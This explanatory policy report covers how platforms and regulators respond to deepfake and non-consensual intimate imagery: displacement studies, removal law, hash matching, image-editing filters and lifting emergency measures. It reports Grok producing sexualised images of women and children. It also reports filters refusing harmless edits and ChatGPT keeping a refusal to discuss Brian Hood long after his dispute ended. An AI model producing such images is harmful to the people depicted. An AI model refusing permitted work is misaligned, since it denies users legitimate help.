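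On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which made it almost certain to become law. A week later MrDeepfakes closed, and its operators blamed a "critical service provider" for permanently withdrawing service. Nobody has confirmed that the bill prompted the provider to act.

The two events came too close together to separate their effects, so Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University treat them as one compound shock in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*. They looked at whether activity on three other sites fell afterwards, which would suggest deterrence, or rose, which would suggest displacement.

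The researchers withheld the names of two of the three sites to avoid sending people there. Site A is a large pornography forum with a section for fakes, where the rules allow only fakes of well-known adults. Site B is an image-sharing site where users can label their own uploads "AI-generated". The third is the board on the anonymous forum 4chan where people request sexual images. In a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from threads there, 86% asked for a fake sexual image of somebody. Users often described the person as a girlfriend, wife, co-worker or classmate.

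#### How a synthetic control works

Posts on a growing site rise regardless of what happens elsewhere, so just comparing posts before and after the shock would be misleading. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro instead estimated how many fakes people would have posted without the shock. They built this estimate, called a synthetic control, from other sections of the same site, which contain ordinary pornography and should not have been affected.

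A computer finds the weighted average of those sections that best matches weekly activity in the fakes section before the shock. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. Applying the same weights to each week after the shock gives a prediction for the fakes section, and the gap between the actual and predicted numbers is the estimated effect. Suppose, for example, that the best match is 70% of one section and 30% of another. If those sections later have 1,000 and 2,000 posts in a week, the prediction for the fakes section is 1,300. If it actually has 1,800, the estimated effect is 500 extra posts that week.

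Such a gap could be due to chance, so the researchers also ran placebo tests. They pretended the shock had hit each comparison section in turn, built a synthetic control for it, and measured how much worse the match became after 28 April. If the match worsens more for the fakes section than for any of 26 others, the p-value is 1/27, or 0.037, because a section chosen at random would come first one time in 27.

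These are the average weekly gaps over the 23 weeks after the House vote.

| Site and section | Gap in posts per week | Placebo rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A, fakes | +737 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Site B, "AI-generated" | +103 | 1st of 51 | 0.020 |
| Site B, "Fakes" | +17 | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 |
| Site B, "Celebrities" | −65 | 8th of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, requests | +3,294 | 1st of 10 | 0.100 |

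The gap equals about half of an average week's posts in Site A's fakes section, a third of those on the 4chan board and a ninth of those under Site B's "AI-generated" label. Site A also gained 111 more newly active contributors a week than predicted, and Site B's label gained 11 more. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the shock mostly moved the activity rather than suppressing it.

#### How far the result can be trusted

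The study is good evidence that the bill and the closure didn't scare people off these three sites, but much weaker evidence that the additional posts came from former MrDeepfakes users.

On Site A, posts began to rise above the predicted level in mid-March, about seven weeks before MrDeepfakes closed, so the closure can't have started the rise. The researchers repeated the analysis as if the shock had come on 16 March, a compliance deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. The average gap between actual and predicted posts barely changed, at 763 a week, but the break from the earlier pattern became far sharper. They can't tell whether users were anticipating the American law or reacting to the British one or something else.

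The 4chan result has a different problem, the outage that ended three days before the House vote. The outage took down the comparison boards too, so it doesn't produce a gap by itself. But the method assumes that nothing severely disrupts the comparison boards, and people with a backlog of requests may have returned faster than people who browse cartoons. Also, with only nine usable comparison boards, the p-value could not have been lower than 0.1, however large the effect. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro count a p-value of 0.1 as significant because it is the lowest possible value, but it doesn't meet the usual threshold of 0.05.

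Users on Site B may have only changed how they label their uploads. If they switched from "Celebrities" to "AI-generated", the number for "AI-generated" would rise and the number for "Celebrities" would fall without any new images. The table shows that pattern, although the fall in "Celebrities" could easily be chance.

Better image generators could also explain part of the rise on all three sites. A new tool that makes fakes easier to produce would increase posts in the fakes sections but not posts of ordinary pornography. The synthetic control can't distinguish this increase from an effect of the shock, because none of the comparison sections depend on AI in the same way.

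The size of the increase is some evidence for this. The researchers list 48,734 posts on MrDeepfakes over its lifetime, which is well under 200 a week on average. Site A alone gained 737. The counts aren't strictly comparable, since one post may contain a long video and another a single picture, but people who moved from MrDeepfakes and kept posting at their old rate would probably account for only a small part of the rise.

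The number of posts is also a poor substitute for the number of views. Videos on MrDeepfakes had averaged about 35,000 views each, and the study has no view counts for the other sites. If people posted three times as many fakes elsewhere (*d* = 3) but each got a tenth as many views (*k* = 0.1), total views would still have fallen by 70%. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro argue that engagement probably grew more than their figures indicate, because requests were rising too. That may be true of these three sites, but it doesn't account for the views lost when MrDeepfakes went offline.

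The study acknowledges that it can't isolate the effect of any one event or rule out other causes, but it takes the size and persistence of the gaps as support for a causal explanation. It also ended in September 2025, months before platforms had to obey the Act's removal rules, so it tested the effect of announcing the law rather than enforcing it.

### What Reddit's bans achieved

Studies of bans on Reddit are more encouraging, although most of them concern hate speech rather than intimate images.

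Chandrasekharan and colleagues compared people who had regularly posted in r/fatpeoplehate or r/CoonTown, a racist forum that Reddit also banned in 2015, with similar users of forums that Reddit had not banned. About 21% of the r/fatpeoplehate regulars stopped posting on Reddit after the ban, compared with 10% of the similar users. Those who stayed used at least 80% fewer of the hateful words typical of the banned forums. The forums they moved to did not become significantly more hateful.

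Part of that 80% is automatic, because people can no longer post slurs in the banned forums. *Can hate speech be banned online?* (Di Lizia and Shevchenko, 2026) points out that the earlier research included what people had written inside those forums. It excludes such posts from its own analysis of Reddit's removal of about 2,000 forums in June 2020, and finds that the affected users wrote about 20% fewer slurs in the rest of Reddit. The two studies cover different forums and count different words, but the 20% figure is the better guide to whether people changed their behaviour, while the 80% figure is closer to what other Reddit users experienced.

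Di Lizia and Shevchenko found no sign that people had re-created the banned forums on Reddit. The forums' most committed members left 10% more comments elsewhere on the site than they would have without the bans, which should reassure companies that delay bans for fear of losing traffic.

Neither study could follow people to other sites. In separate work, Chandrasekharan and colleagues found 1,536 r/fatpeoplehate usernames on Voat, equivalent to about 7% of the regulars they had studied. The true number of users who moved was probably higher, since some would have chosen new names. The team concluded that Reddit had made these users "someone else's problem" and probably hadn't made the internet as a whole less hateful.

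#### Communities that moved together

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) followed two communities that moved from Reddit to their own websites. r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, moved when Reddit stopped most of its members from posting. r/Incels, a misogynistic forum for men who say they can't find a partner, moved when Reddit banned it. The researchers compared the 120 days before each move with the 120 days after it.

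Daily posts fell by 55% for the Trump community and by 73% for the incel community, and both attracted fewer newcomers. The average number of posts per member rose because the most active members were the most likely to move. The researchers found 8,937 people who used the same name before and after the move, and these people typically posted less than they had on Reddit.

The Trump community became more extreme in some respects. Among posts that mentioned its favourite targets, such as Democrats, the share that a classifier rated as severely toxic rose by 42%. The same individuals became more toxic, so the change wasn't only due to which users had moved. In the incel community, toxicity did not change significantly.

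With these figures, *d* is 0.45 for the Trump community. If *k* is 1.42, matching the rise in toxicity, the move still prevented 36% of the harm. Each surviving post would have had to become 2.2 times as harmful to cancel the benefit, or 3.7 times as harmful for the incel community. These estimates are rough. Some members went to places the researchers did not track, which makes *d* too low, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues warn that nobody knows how toxic language translates into harm outside the forum. A smaller group can organise harassment better if its remaining members are the most determined.

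They also conclude that a community largely stops growing once it leaves a big platform, so the earlier the platform acts, the smaller the group that moves.

#### The ban on Reddit's deepfake forum

Reddit acted early against its deepfake forum, r/deepfakes, banning it in February 2018 after it became widely known in December 2017. The website MrDeepfakes went online eight days after the ban.

The discussion forum on MrDeepfakes averaged about 725 posts a month from the start of 2020 to August 2021, which was 9.5% of the activity on r/deepfakes in its busiest month, according to *Studying the Online Deepfake Community* (Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues, 2023). By this measure, activity fell by more than 90%. But the comparison uses a single month when the press was writing about deepfakes, and some of that interest would have faded anyway. It also leaves out the videos, which were the main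 purpose of MrDeepfakes and later got more than a billion views.

The ban therefore looks like a success if we count forum posts and a failure if we count videos. We can't tell from either count whether the ban helped, because nobody knows how large r/deepfakes would have become. The subreddit had gained about 90,000 subscribers in two months, on a site where millions of people could come across it by accident. If Reddit had left it open, it might have reached an even bigger audience than MrDeepfakes did.

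MrDeepfakes grew with help from other sites. Timmerman and colleagues sampled 30 YouTube tutorials on making deepfakes and found that 57% linked to software whose download pages sent users to MrDeepfakes for help. Those tutorials had 87% of the views. After a ban, a company can reduce displacement by checking whether its own pages or search results lead people to the replacement, and by asking other mainstream services to do the same.

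Timmerman and colleagues also found that members had come to see MrDeepfakes as the only place left to them. This concentration on one site made it powerful, but it also meant a single supplier could bring it down.

### Which substitutes exist now

Someone blocked from using one image generator in 2026 has far more alternatives than a member of r/deepfakes had in 2018. These alternatives differ in how easily a newcomer can use them and how many people see the results.

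Request boards take no skill to use, but they are unreliable. *From Celebrities to Anyone* identifies 16,876 requests on 4chan's board between 27 January and 8 March 2026, three-quarters of them for images of people who weren't famous. The researchers could match answers to only 22.6% of the requests. The share answered is probably higher, because their software relied on recognising faces. Even so, someone used to a chatbot that replies in seconds would find the board slow and frustrating.

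The board also depends heavily on a few volunteers. The researchers identified 61 people who had each posted at least five fakes under a consistent name. Together they produced 21% of the total. Requests peaked when the most prolific of them started new threads. Some demanded the victim's name and her relationship to the person asking, which makes the abuse more personal and raises *k*. Others used their free work to advertise paid services in private chats, which victims and researchers can't easily monitor.

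"Nudifying" apps and websites are much closer substitutes for a chatbot, because their users don't have to wait for a volunteer. Ding and colleagues cite a January 2026 count by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, that found 55 apps able to digitally undress women in Google's app store and 47 in Apple's. The apps had 705 million downloads in total, though downloads don't measure how many people used them for abuse. Both companies removed dozens of the apps after the press reported on them. An audit of 85 nudifying websites found that 62 used hosting or content delivery services from Amazon or Cloudflare.

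Models that people run on their own computers are harder to use but almost impossible to withdraw. On the 4chan board, about 42% of the fully synthetic images came from one family of downloadable models, and two-thirds of the videos came from another model. Users also shared links to customised versions for making sexual images. Nearly all of these versions came from a single archive. The original hosts had already deleted 63% of the models in that archive at least once, which made them harder to find but left them available.

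Ding and colleagues note that researchers haven't yet studied how a measure against one kind of technology affects the others. Nobody knows, for example, what share of people shut out of a chatbot then install an app. The number of alternatives shows only that displacement is possible.

### Why a built-in audience matters

Restricting a mainstream service should displace a smaller share of the abuse than closing a specialist site. People visit a specialist site because they already want fake sexual images, so many will look for another when it closes. A large social network also exposes the practice to people who would never have looked for it. Many people who asked Grok to undress someone had just seen others do it, and wouldn't necessarily join an anonymous forum to continue.

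The network supplies viewers as well as makers. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues say the two Reddit communities shrank because they lost the "power of the distribution", meaning that Reddit had made them easy to find. The network also brings intimate images to people who know the victim, as Grok's public replies did. *From Celebrities to Anyone* found that images of people who weren't famous rarely left the thread where they first appeared. 4chan threads disappear within days, although outside archives keep copies.

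The specialist sites are also too small to replace a mainstream generator quickly. The 4chan board produced 24,105 fakes in 41 days, or about 590 a day. Conger and colleagues estimated that Grok was posting about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day in early January. If the board had doubled its output to serve people leaving Grok, the extra 590 images a day would have replaced about 0.3% of Grok's. Each extra image would have had to do about 340 times as much harm as a Grok image to cancel the benefit of stopping Grok.

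That comparison has two weaknesses. Most of Grok's images showed women in revealing clothes, while the board's were sexually explicit, so *k* could be well above 1 for some victims. Apps and websites can also handle far more requests than volunteers can. But their users receive the images privately and must find an audience for them, so many images that would have appeared in public on X would reach fewer people.

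No published study measures how many people moved from Grok to other services in January 2026. The 4chan data begin on 27 January, almost two weeks after X announced its rule against revealing edits, so they can't show a change. A rough comparison with figures for 2024–25 is also inconclusive, because the board had about a third more posts a week in early 2026 but fewer threads, and the two teams collected their data differently.

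### How a company can look for displacement

It is best to start measuring displacement before the restriction takes effect, because without earlier counts a company can't tell a surge on another service from the usual level. The company could choose a few likely destinations in advance and count the new abusive posts there each week, without saving any images. It should also count posts in unrelated sections of the same sites, for the same reason that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used them.

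Counting for a few days isn't enough. MrDeepfakes opened eight days after Reddit's ban and took years to reach its full size. A company could check after a week, a month and six months, and record anything else that might explain a change, such as an outage, a new law or a better generator.

Public counts will leave out abuse in private chats and apps. Helplines for victims can provide some of the missing information, because they hear where people found the images. A company could ask them whether the sources have changed since the restriction began, without asking for names. If one person is the main target, someone she trusts can search for her images on other services and report them there. This helps protect her and gives the company a rough idea of how much of the abuse has moved and who can still see it.

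## Replacing the crude measure with targeted removal, and lifting it

A coarse measure only gives the company time to remove the existing images and find a more precise way to stop new ones. Unless the company does both, the abuse will resume when the measure ends, or the measure will never end.

### Evidence and a single contact

Staff should save evidence before they delete anything, because a post may be the only record of who made an image. *Reporting Revenge Porn* (2021), an analysis of how platforms take reports, treats preserving the material for the courts as a task alongside finding and removing it. For each image, the company should keep the file, the address of the post, the account and the time, as well as the request and the user's uploaded photograph if its own generator made the image. Only a few people should have access to this archive, since a leak could spread the images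 again. Sexual images of children need separate handling because possessing them is a crime. Staff should report them through the legal channel and make no copies of their own.

The person depicted needs one contact at the company who can see all her reports, but she usually gets a web form. *Mapping the Burden*, a June 2026 white paper from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, calls reporting systems "opaque, inconsistent, and burdensome" and criticises the lack of human support after a report. The center also reports that some platforms hide the content only from the person who reported it. She may then believe the image is gone while her colleagues can still see it, so her contact should check each removal from an account with no connection to her.

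Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has asked platforms to give every removal request an identifying number, according to *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*. The number makes a request easier to follow up, but the victim still has to find the images. Li Qiwei, a researcher at the University of Michigan, says in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) that victims must search for the images themselves, document them, report them and start again when they reappear on another site. A company can take over most of this work on its own service, which it can search far more thoroughly than a victim can.

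### What happened to reports on X

*Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested how X responds to reports of non-consensual nudity. The researchers generated nude pictures of five fictional women, checked that none resembled a real person, and posted each picture once from each of ten new accounts. Posing as the women, they reported 25 of the 50 posts as copyright infringement and the other 25 as non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 posts reported for copyright infringement within 25 hours, taking about 20 hours on average. It removed none of the posts reported as non-consensual nudity within three weeks.

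X also temporarily suspended the five accounts reported for copyright but did nothing to the other five, although its policy called for permanently suspending anyone who first posts such an image. In a preliminary test, reporting one copy of a picture left a second copy online, even when the same account had posted both.

The sample is smaller than it looks, because X handled pictures of the same woman in batches. But even if we count only the ten accounts, chance would produce such a clean split less than 1% of the time. A bigger doubt is that X may have responded better to real victims who could prove who they were, since its nudity form asked for official identification, which a fictional woman doesn't have.

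Li and colleagues attribute the difference to US federal law, which required X to promptly remove material that infringed copyright but did not then require it to remove intimate images. Copyright is a poor substitute for a law on intimate images because it normally belongs to whoever took the photograph, and because X gives the complainant's name and street address to the person who posted the image. Copyright notices can also be slow elsewhere. In *A Law of One's Own*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that web hosts removed only 4% of reported URLs within 48 hours.

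X's clean-up during the Grok outbreak was incomplete too. CCDH found that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still publicly accessible on X on 15 January 2026, the day after X announced its rule against revealing edits. X didn't need user reports to find these images, because Grok's own account had posted them. X could have hidden all the pictures the account posted during the outbreak and restored the harmless ones after review.

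### How hash matching finds copies

Once a moderator has confirmed that an image is abusive, hash matching can find other copies by comparing digital fingerprints, called hashes. The simplest type, cryptographic matching, detects only exact copies, because changing a single pixel changes the hash. Perceptual matching bases the hash on what the image looks like, so it can also detect copies with small edits.

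A basic perceptual method works as follows:

1. The software shrinks the picture to a grid of grey squares, nine across and eight down, which removes fine detail.
2. In each row, it compares every square with the one to its right and records a 1 if the left square is brighter and a 0 if it isn't. Eight comparisons in each of eight rows give a fingerprint of 64 digits.
3. When somebody uploads a picture, the software makes its fingerprint in the same way and counts how many digits differ from each fingerprint on the list.
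4. If the number of differences is at or below a set limit, the software reports a match.

Saving a picture at lower quality or brightening it slightly leaves most squares in the same order of brightness, so perhaps three digits change, whereas two unrelated pictures differ in about 32 digits.

A higher limit catches more edited copies but also produces more false matches. If fingerprints were random, a limit of 10 would give two unrelated pictures about a one in 100 million chance of matching. But the software compares each upload with the whole list, so if the list held a million fingerprints, about 1% of harmless uploads would match something. A limit of 5 would reduce that to about one upload in two million but miss more edited copies. Real pictures often share patterns, such as a bright sky above dark ground, so false matches would be more common than they would be with random fingerprints.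 Working systems use longer fingerprints to reduce false matches.

Bigger edits can push a copy past any reasonable matching limit, so moderators have to add altered versions to the list as they find them. One new fingerprint can save them a lot of work. Facebook caught 1.5 million copies of the Christchurch video in the first day, or nearly 1,900 for each variant it found.

Hash matching misses newly generated images because its list contains only images that somebody has already found. Two pictures made from the same written request can differ in pose, background and lighting, and their fingerprints may be no closer than those of unrelated pictures. An edited photograph may still match the original if the generator changes only the clothes. A company could therefore fingerprint the photographs of a victim that abusers keep uploading and, with her agreement, make its generator refuse to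 edit them. Abusers could still use other photographs of her.

Lists of abusive images are also harder to build for adults than for children. Ding and Suresh point out that every sexually explicit image of a child is illegal, so companies can draw on existing police databases, but nobody can tell from a picture whether an adult consented. StopNCII, a database shared by several platforms, relies on the people depicted to create a fingerprint of the picture on their own device and submit it without sending the picture. This protects their privacy, but no reviewer checks the picture, so somebody could submit a lawful image they want to suppress.

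### The 48-hour rule in the United States

Since 19 May 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act has required platforms in the United States to remove an intimate image, whether real or AI-generated, within 48 hours of a valid request. *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, lists four elements of a valid request: a signature, enough information to find the image, a good-faith statement that the person depicted did not consent, and contact details. The person depicted can make the request or authorise someone else to do so.

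The platform must also remove copies, which the FTC, the rule's enforcer, describes as "known identical copies". Orrick notes that it is uncertain how hard a platform must look for them. A slightly edited copy isn't identical, so a platform could obey the law with cryptographic matching and still leave much of an outbreak online. The FTC encourages platforms to hash removed images and share the hashes, according to Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act*.

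Early enforcement against platforms has mostly been warnings. Ferguson wrote to 15 large companies, including X and Meta, shortly before the deadline. The FTC then warned 12 companies offering "nudify" tools that they appeared to be breaking the law by giving victims no way to request removal. Each violation can cost $53,088. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains that victims can complain to the agency if a platform misses the removal deadline. The FTC doesn't appear to have sued a platform under the Act yet. In *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026), advocates told Axios that strong implementation would require taking companies to court.

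Prosecutors have moved faster with the Act's criminal provisions, which took effect a year earlier. *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*, by NCOSE, which campaigned for the law, reports a first conviction in April 2026 and the seizure of two website domains that spread AI-generated sexual images.

#### The risk of false notices

Many civil society groups warned Congress that the removal rule was "ripe for abuse", and Congress ignored them, according to Techdirt (2026). Somebody could falsely report a lawful picture to silence the person who posted it. The Act gives platforms little reason to refuse such requests. It protects them from liability if they remove lawful material in good faith, as Mondaq explains, but they risk a fine if they leave unlawful material up. If a platform thinks ignoring a request carries a 1% chance of a fine, its expected penalty is about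 $530, far more than it earns from an ordinary post.

Li shares this worry despite having shown that legal pressure works, and told Hindi that the harder question is "what else might come down along with it". A platform can limit the damage by telling uploaders why it removed a post, letting them appeal and tracking people who file repeated false requests. It can also hide a doubtful post while a person reviews it during the 48 hours. These steps won't help if the platform removes everything automatically and has nobody to read the appeals.

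Li's audit took place before the removal rule applied. Repeating it now, with an extra group of false notices about lawful pictures, would test whether the law works as intended and whether this objection is right.

### Ofcom's hash-matching rules

The British rules go further than the American ones because they don't depend on a victim finding each copy. In *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026), Ofcom decided to recommend hash matching for large services with a medium or high risk of intimate image abuse, and for high-risk services that specialise in pornography, store or share files, or have more than 700,000 monthly users in Britain. The measures took effect on 30 September.

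Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) proposes that services use perceptual matching where feasible, check existing posts within a reasonable time, and check new ones before or soon after people can see them. The first time an upload matches a hash that no reviewer has verified, the service should treat the upload as suspicious and review it. It may remove later matches automatically if it is confident enough in the technology. This is a sensible answer to the weakness of victim-submitted hashes, because the review should catch a false submission at its first match.

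Ofcom also expects services to delete wrong hashes, have people check a suitable share of matches, and review the balance between missed copies and false matches at least every six months. But the measure applies only to content communicated publicly, so it doesn't cover private group chats.

By 26 October, Ofcom had opened investigations into the providers of two adult services and contacted 25 high-risk services, according to its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026). Several services were adopting StopNCII's system, while several others had geoblocked British users instead. Ofcom says Britain has also legislated for removal within 48 hours.

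### Filters that refuse abusive edits

For an image generator, the precise substitute for a shutdown is a filter that refuses abusive requests and allows the rest.

In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026), Yang, Wu and colleagues tested such filters with 660 pictures, half safe and half unsafe. They paired each picture with each of nine instructions and sent all 5,940 combinations to four editing systems. Some instructions were neutral, such as to improve the quality. Others asked the system to hide sensitive details, or to add or emphasise harmful content.

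| System | Harmful instructions blocked | Neutral edits of unsafe pictures blocked | Harmless edits blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 87.1% | 24.2% | 14.0% |
| GPT Image | 81.6% | 22.4% | 11.5% |
| Qwen through Alibaba's service | 7.2% | 12.0% | 4.7% |
| Qwen on the researchers' own computers | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gemini and GPT Image responded much more to the wording than to the picture. They recognised unsafe sexual pictures better than most other kinds of unsafe picture, but this helps little against undressing requests, which usually start from an ordinary photograph of a clothed woman. In a second test that is closer to this situation, using 200 everyday photographs, Gemini blocked 88.8% of the harmful instructions and GPT Image only 68.5%. They refused 3.6% and 0.7% of harmless edits to these photographs, respectively.

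The benchmark has no category for intimate images of real people, and it counts any returned picture as "allowed", even a harmless one. ChatGPT and Gemini declined every request in Reuters' January test, so they may handle undressing requests better than requests for harmful edits in general.

The rates from everyday photographs give a rough idea of what a company gains by replacing a shutdown with a filter. The table assumes a million editing requests a day, 1% of them abusive.

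| Measure | Abusive requests stopped | Abusive requests allowed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing switched off | 10,000 | 0 | 990,000 |
| Filter with Gemini's rates | 8,880 | 1,120 | 35,640 |
| Filter with GPT Image's rates | 6,850 | 3,150 | 6,930 |

Either filter would spare more than 96% of the harmless edits, but more than a thousand successful abusive requests a day could still be an emergency. Persistent users would make the problem worse, because if each attempt has an independent 11.2% chance of getting past the filter, someone who tries five times has a 45% chance of succeeding at least once. Suspending an account's editing function after two refusals would cut that to 21%, so a filter needs a rule about repeat offenders.

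Filters that worked under the old rule can also fail under a new emergency rule. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 265 pictures under varying policies, with almost every picture allowed under one policy and forbidden under another. Six specialised filters were right 47–53% of the time, about as often as guessing would be. The best existing general model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 74.2%, while people scored 89%. The team's own larger filter averaged 78.1%, but only 69.9% on policies unlike those in its training.

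Song and colleagues chose borderline cases, so these filters should do better on ordinary uploads. But a hastily written rule about "revealing clothing" creates many borderline cases. Before relying on a filter to enforce such a rule, a company should test the filter on a few hundred pictures that reviewers have labelled under the new rule.

### Measuring what remains

A company needs a baseline from before the outbreak to decide whether it can lift a measure. Comparing current abuse with the peak is misleading because abuse usually falls from a peak even without a measure. If nobody measured the earlier level, reviewers can sample stored posts from an ordinary week and apply the current definition of abuse.

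Reviewers should estimate prevalence from a random sample rather than from user reports. The number of items they need is:

*n = z² × p × (1 − p) / E²*

Here *p* is the expected prevalence, *E* is the margin of error and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. To estimate a prevalence near 10% to within 2 percentage points, reviewers need 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.02², or about 864 items. They need about the same number whether the service has a million posts or a billion, and a few people can check that many in a day.

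| Expected prevalence | Margin of error | Random items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 points | 864 |
| 10% | 1 point | 3,457 |
| 1% | 0.2 points | 9,508 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 points | 95,944 |

Detecting a change in prevalence takes a larger sample than estimating prevalence once. With 864 items before and 864 after, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.7 points, so a measured fall from 10% to 8% could be chance. Reviewers' mistakes distort the estimate more as abuse becomes rarer. If the true prevalence is 0.1% and reviewers wrongly flag one harmless item in a hundred, the measured prevalence will be about 1.1%.

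A company that wants to know what people see should sample views rather than posts, because a random sample of posts counts a picture with three views the same as one with three million. For a generator, it should sample requests as well as finished pictures.

#### Appeals and overblocking

Successful appeals are a warning that a measure is blocking legitimate use, but they greatly undercount it because most people give up or reword the request instead of appealing. Suppose a filter refuses 100,000 requests in a week, 200 users appeal and 120 of them win. The company then knows of 120 mistakes, but if reviewers check a random sample of the refusals and find that 20% were harmless, the true number is about 20,000.

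The 60% success rate of the appeals, by contrast, overstates the share of wrong decisions, because people are more likely to appeal when they have done nothing wrong. A full shutdown may produce no appeals, so the company has to estimate how much harmless use it blocked from the level before the shutdown.

### Lifting the measure in stages

A company can learn more by restoring a function gradually than by switching it back on for everyone at once. After recruited testers have failed to break the new safeguards, it could reopen photo editing to a randomly chosen 1% of accounts and keep the results out of public replies. If those accounts produce little abuse, it could expand access to 10% and then to everyone, and restore public replies last. Comparing the reopened accounts with those still waiting makes it easier to separate the effect of reopening from the effect of a change in the news.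 If a measure has to end for everyone at once, a synthetic control is a weaker alternative.

Each stage has to be large enough to reveal a problem. If one request in 10,000 produces an abusive image, a stage with 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of showing none. The company would need about 30,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

The following exit criteria are examples, and a company would have to adjust the numbers to the harm at stake.

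| Measure | Sample exit criterion | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Name block in search | No abusive image in the top 100 results of any tab, in six checks over 24 hours | Block the name only with sexual terms |
| Shutdown of photo editing | No sexual image of a real person in 3,000 varied test requests across all entrances | Reopen to 1% of accounts |
| Rate limit on sharing | At most 3 abusive items in a random 864 on each of three days | Raise the limit in steps |
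| National block | Refusal rate in the regulator's own published test meets a standard set in advance | Restore access and repeat the test after a month |

The number 3,000 comes from the rule of thumb that if a test finds no failures in *n* independent attempts, the true failure rate is probably below 3/*n*, which here is one in 1,000. At that rate, a generator that receives 10,000 abusive requests a day could still fulfil up to ten of them, so testing and monitoring have to continue after the company restores the function. If the failures include sexual images of children, the company should close the function again, however low the failure rate. The rate-limit criterion also allows for chance, since finding 3 items in 864 suggests a true share below 1%.

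Every measure should also expire on a set date unless a named manager renews it and records why. Safeguards against illegal images are the exception and should stay until something at least as effective replaces them.

If the company has lifted a measure too early, the reopened accounts will produce more abuse than the others, moderators will keep adding new images to the hash list, or the victim's contact will hear of new fakes. A steady flow of refused requests is an earlier warning, because it means people still want to make the images and only the filter is stopping them. The company should then go back one stage rather than shut everything down, unless it can't tell where the images are coming from.

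A measure has probably stayed in place too long if random samples have been clean for days and almost everything it stops is harmless. It has probably also stayed too long if staff can't say what condition must be met before they lift it. Teams often keep a measure too long because they are waiting for reports to reach zero, but a large service always receives some, including false ones. ChatGPT was still refusing to discuss Brian Hood long after his dispute with OpenAI had ended. An expiry date would have forced someone to review whether the block was still needed.

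## Writing the response plan in advance

People dealing with an outbreak have little time to decide who may switch off a function outside working hours, or how a restriction should end. A company that decides this beforehand can act in the first hours, when it can prevent the most harm. Regulators and standards bodies have begun to ask companies for written plans, but mostly for other kinds of emergency.

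### Ofcom's crisis protocol

The most detailed official model is Ofcom's *Crisis response protocol* (2026), which the British regulator published on 9 June. Ofcom developed it after online posts fuelled the riots that followed the 2024 Southport murders. Ofcom's *Stopping illegal content going viral in a crisis* (2026) gives a livestreamed terrorist attack as another example of a crisis.

Ofcom defines a crisis as an "extraordinary situation" with "a serious threat to public safety in the UK". It must also be highly likely that a significant increase in certain illegal content, or content harmful to children, helped cause the situation or results from it. A crisis can be local, and an event abroad can count if it endangers people in the UK.

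A company covered by the measure should write an internal protocol before a crisis. The protocol lists the warning signs staff will watch for, such as a rise in complaints or information from police, charities and other services. It sets up a response team senior enough to make quick decisions and explains how the company will handle the extra content. Once the company decides that a crisis is happening or likely, it should deploy the team "as soon as reasonably practicable".

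Ofcom suggests that the team could move moderators to the problem, give them extra guidance and search for related posts. None of these is a coarse measure. The British and Irish Law Education Technology Association (BILETA) had told Ofcom that a crisis might justify temporarily overriding non-essential functions, but Ofcom did not add this to its examples.

During a crisis, large services should also open a dedicated line through which police can send them urgent information. Police can't use it to bypass the normal legal process for requesting users' data. Small services don't need such a line, partly because police might otherwise have to manage hundreds of them.

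The protocol stops when the crisis ends or after 90 days, whichever comes first. The company then writes a review that records its key decisions and assesses whether the protocol is still suitable. Ofcom suggests but does not require a fuller log of why and when each decision was made, and by which team. The 90-day limit applies only to the protocol, so a company could keep a restriction by making it part of its ordinary procedures, which Ofcom expects companies to have adjusted by then.

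Planning is cheap for a large service. Ofcom's estimates for writing the protocol, training the team, opening the line to the police and reviewing one crisis add up to between £14,400 and £47,000. This excludes the cost of taking moderators away from other work.

The measures took effect on 2 November 2026, according to *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, a running summary of the Act by the law firm Reed Smith. They cover large services where users share content if the risk of the relevant harms is at least medium, and smaller ones if the risk is high. Search engines are exempt. According to the *Explanatory Memorandum to Draft Amendments (No. 2) to the Illegal Content Codes* from DSIT, the British technology ministry, a company may use another method that is equally effective, but the law treats any company that follows the code as compliant.

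#### What critics told Ofcom

Some respondents to the consultation feared that the measures would give the government emergency powers over speech. Ofcom replied that each company decides whether there is a crisis on its service, and that neither the regulator nor the state can declare one. *Ofcom introduces crisis response measures under the Online Safety Act codes* (Antoniou, 2026) also describes the measures as preparation by companies rather than intervention by the regulator. However, ministers can direct Ofcom to issue a notice requiring a company to state publicly what it is doing about a threat, and the company should consider that notice when it decides whether a crisis exists.

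Ofcom accepts that a company might put speed before accuracy and remove lawful posts, including journalism and political or religious speech. It also accepts that a mistaken removal could leave a false record that someone posted illegal content. It responds that it doesn't recommend moderating this way, that crises are rare, and that the danger to the public can justify more mistakes.

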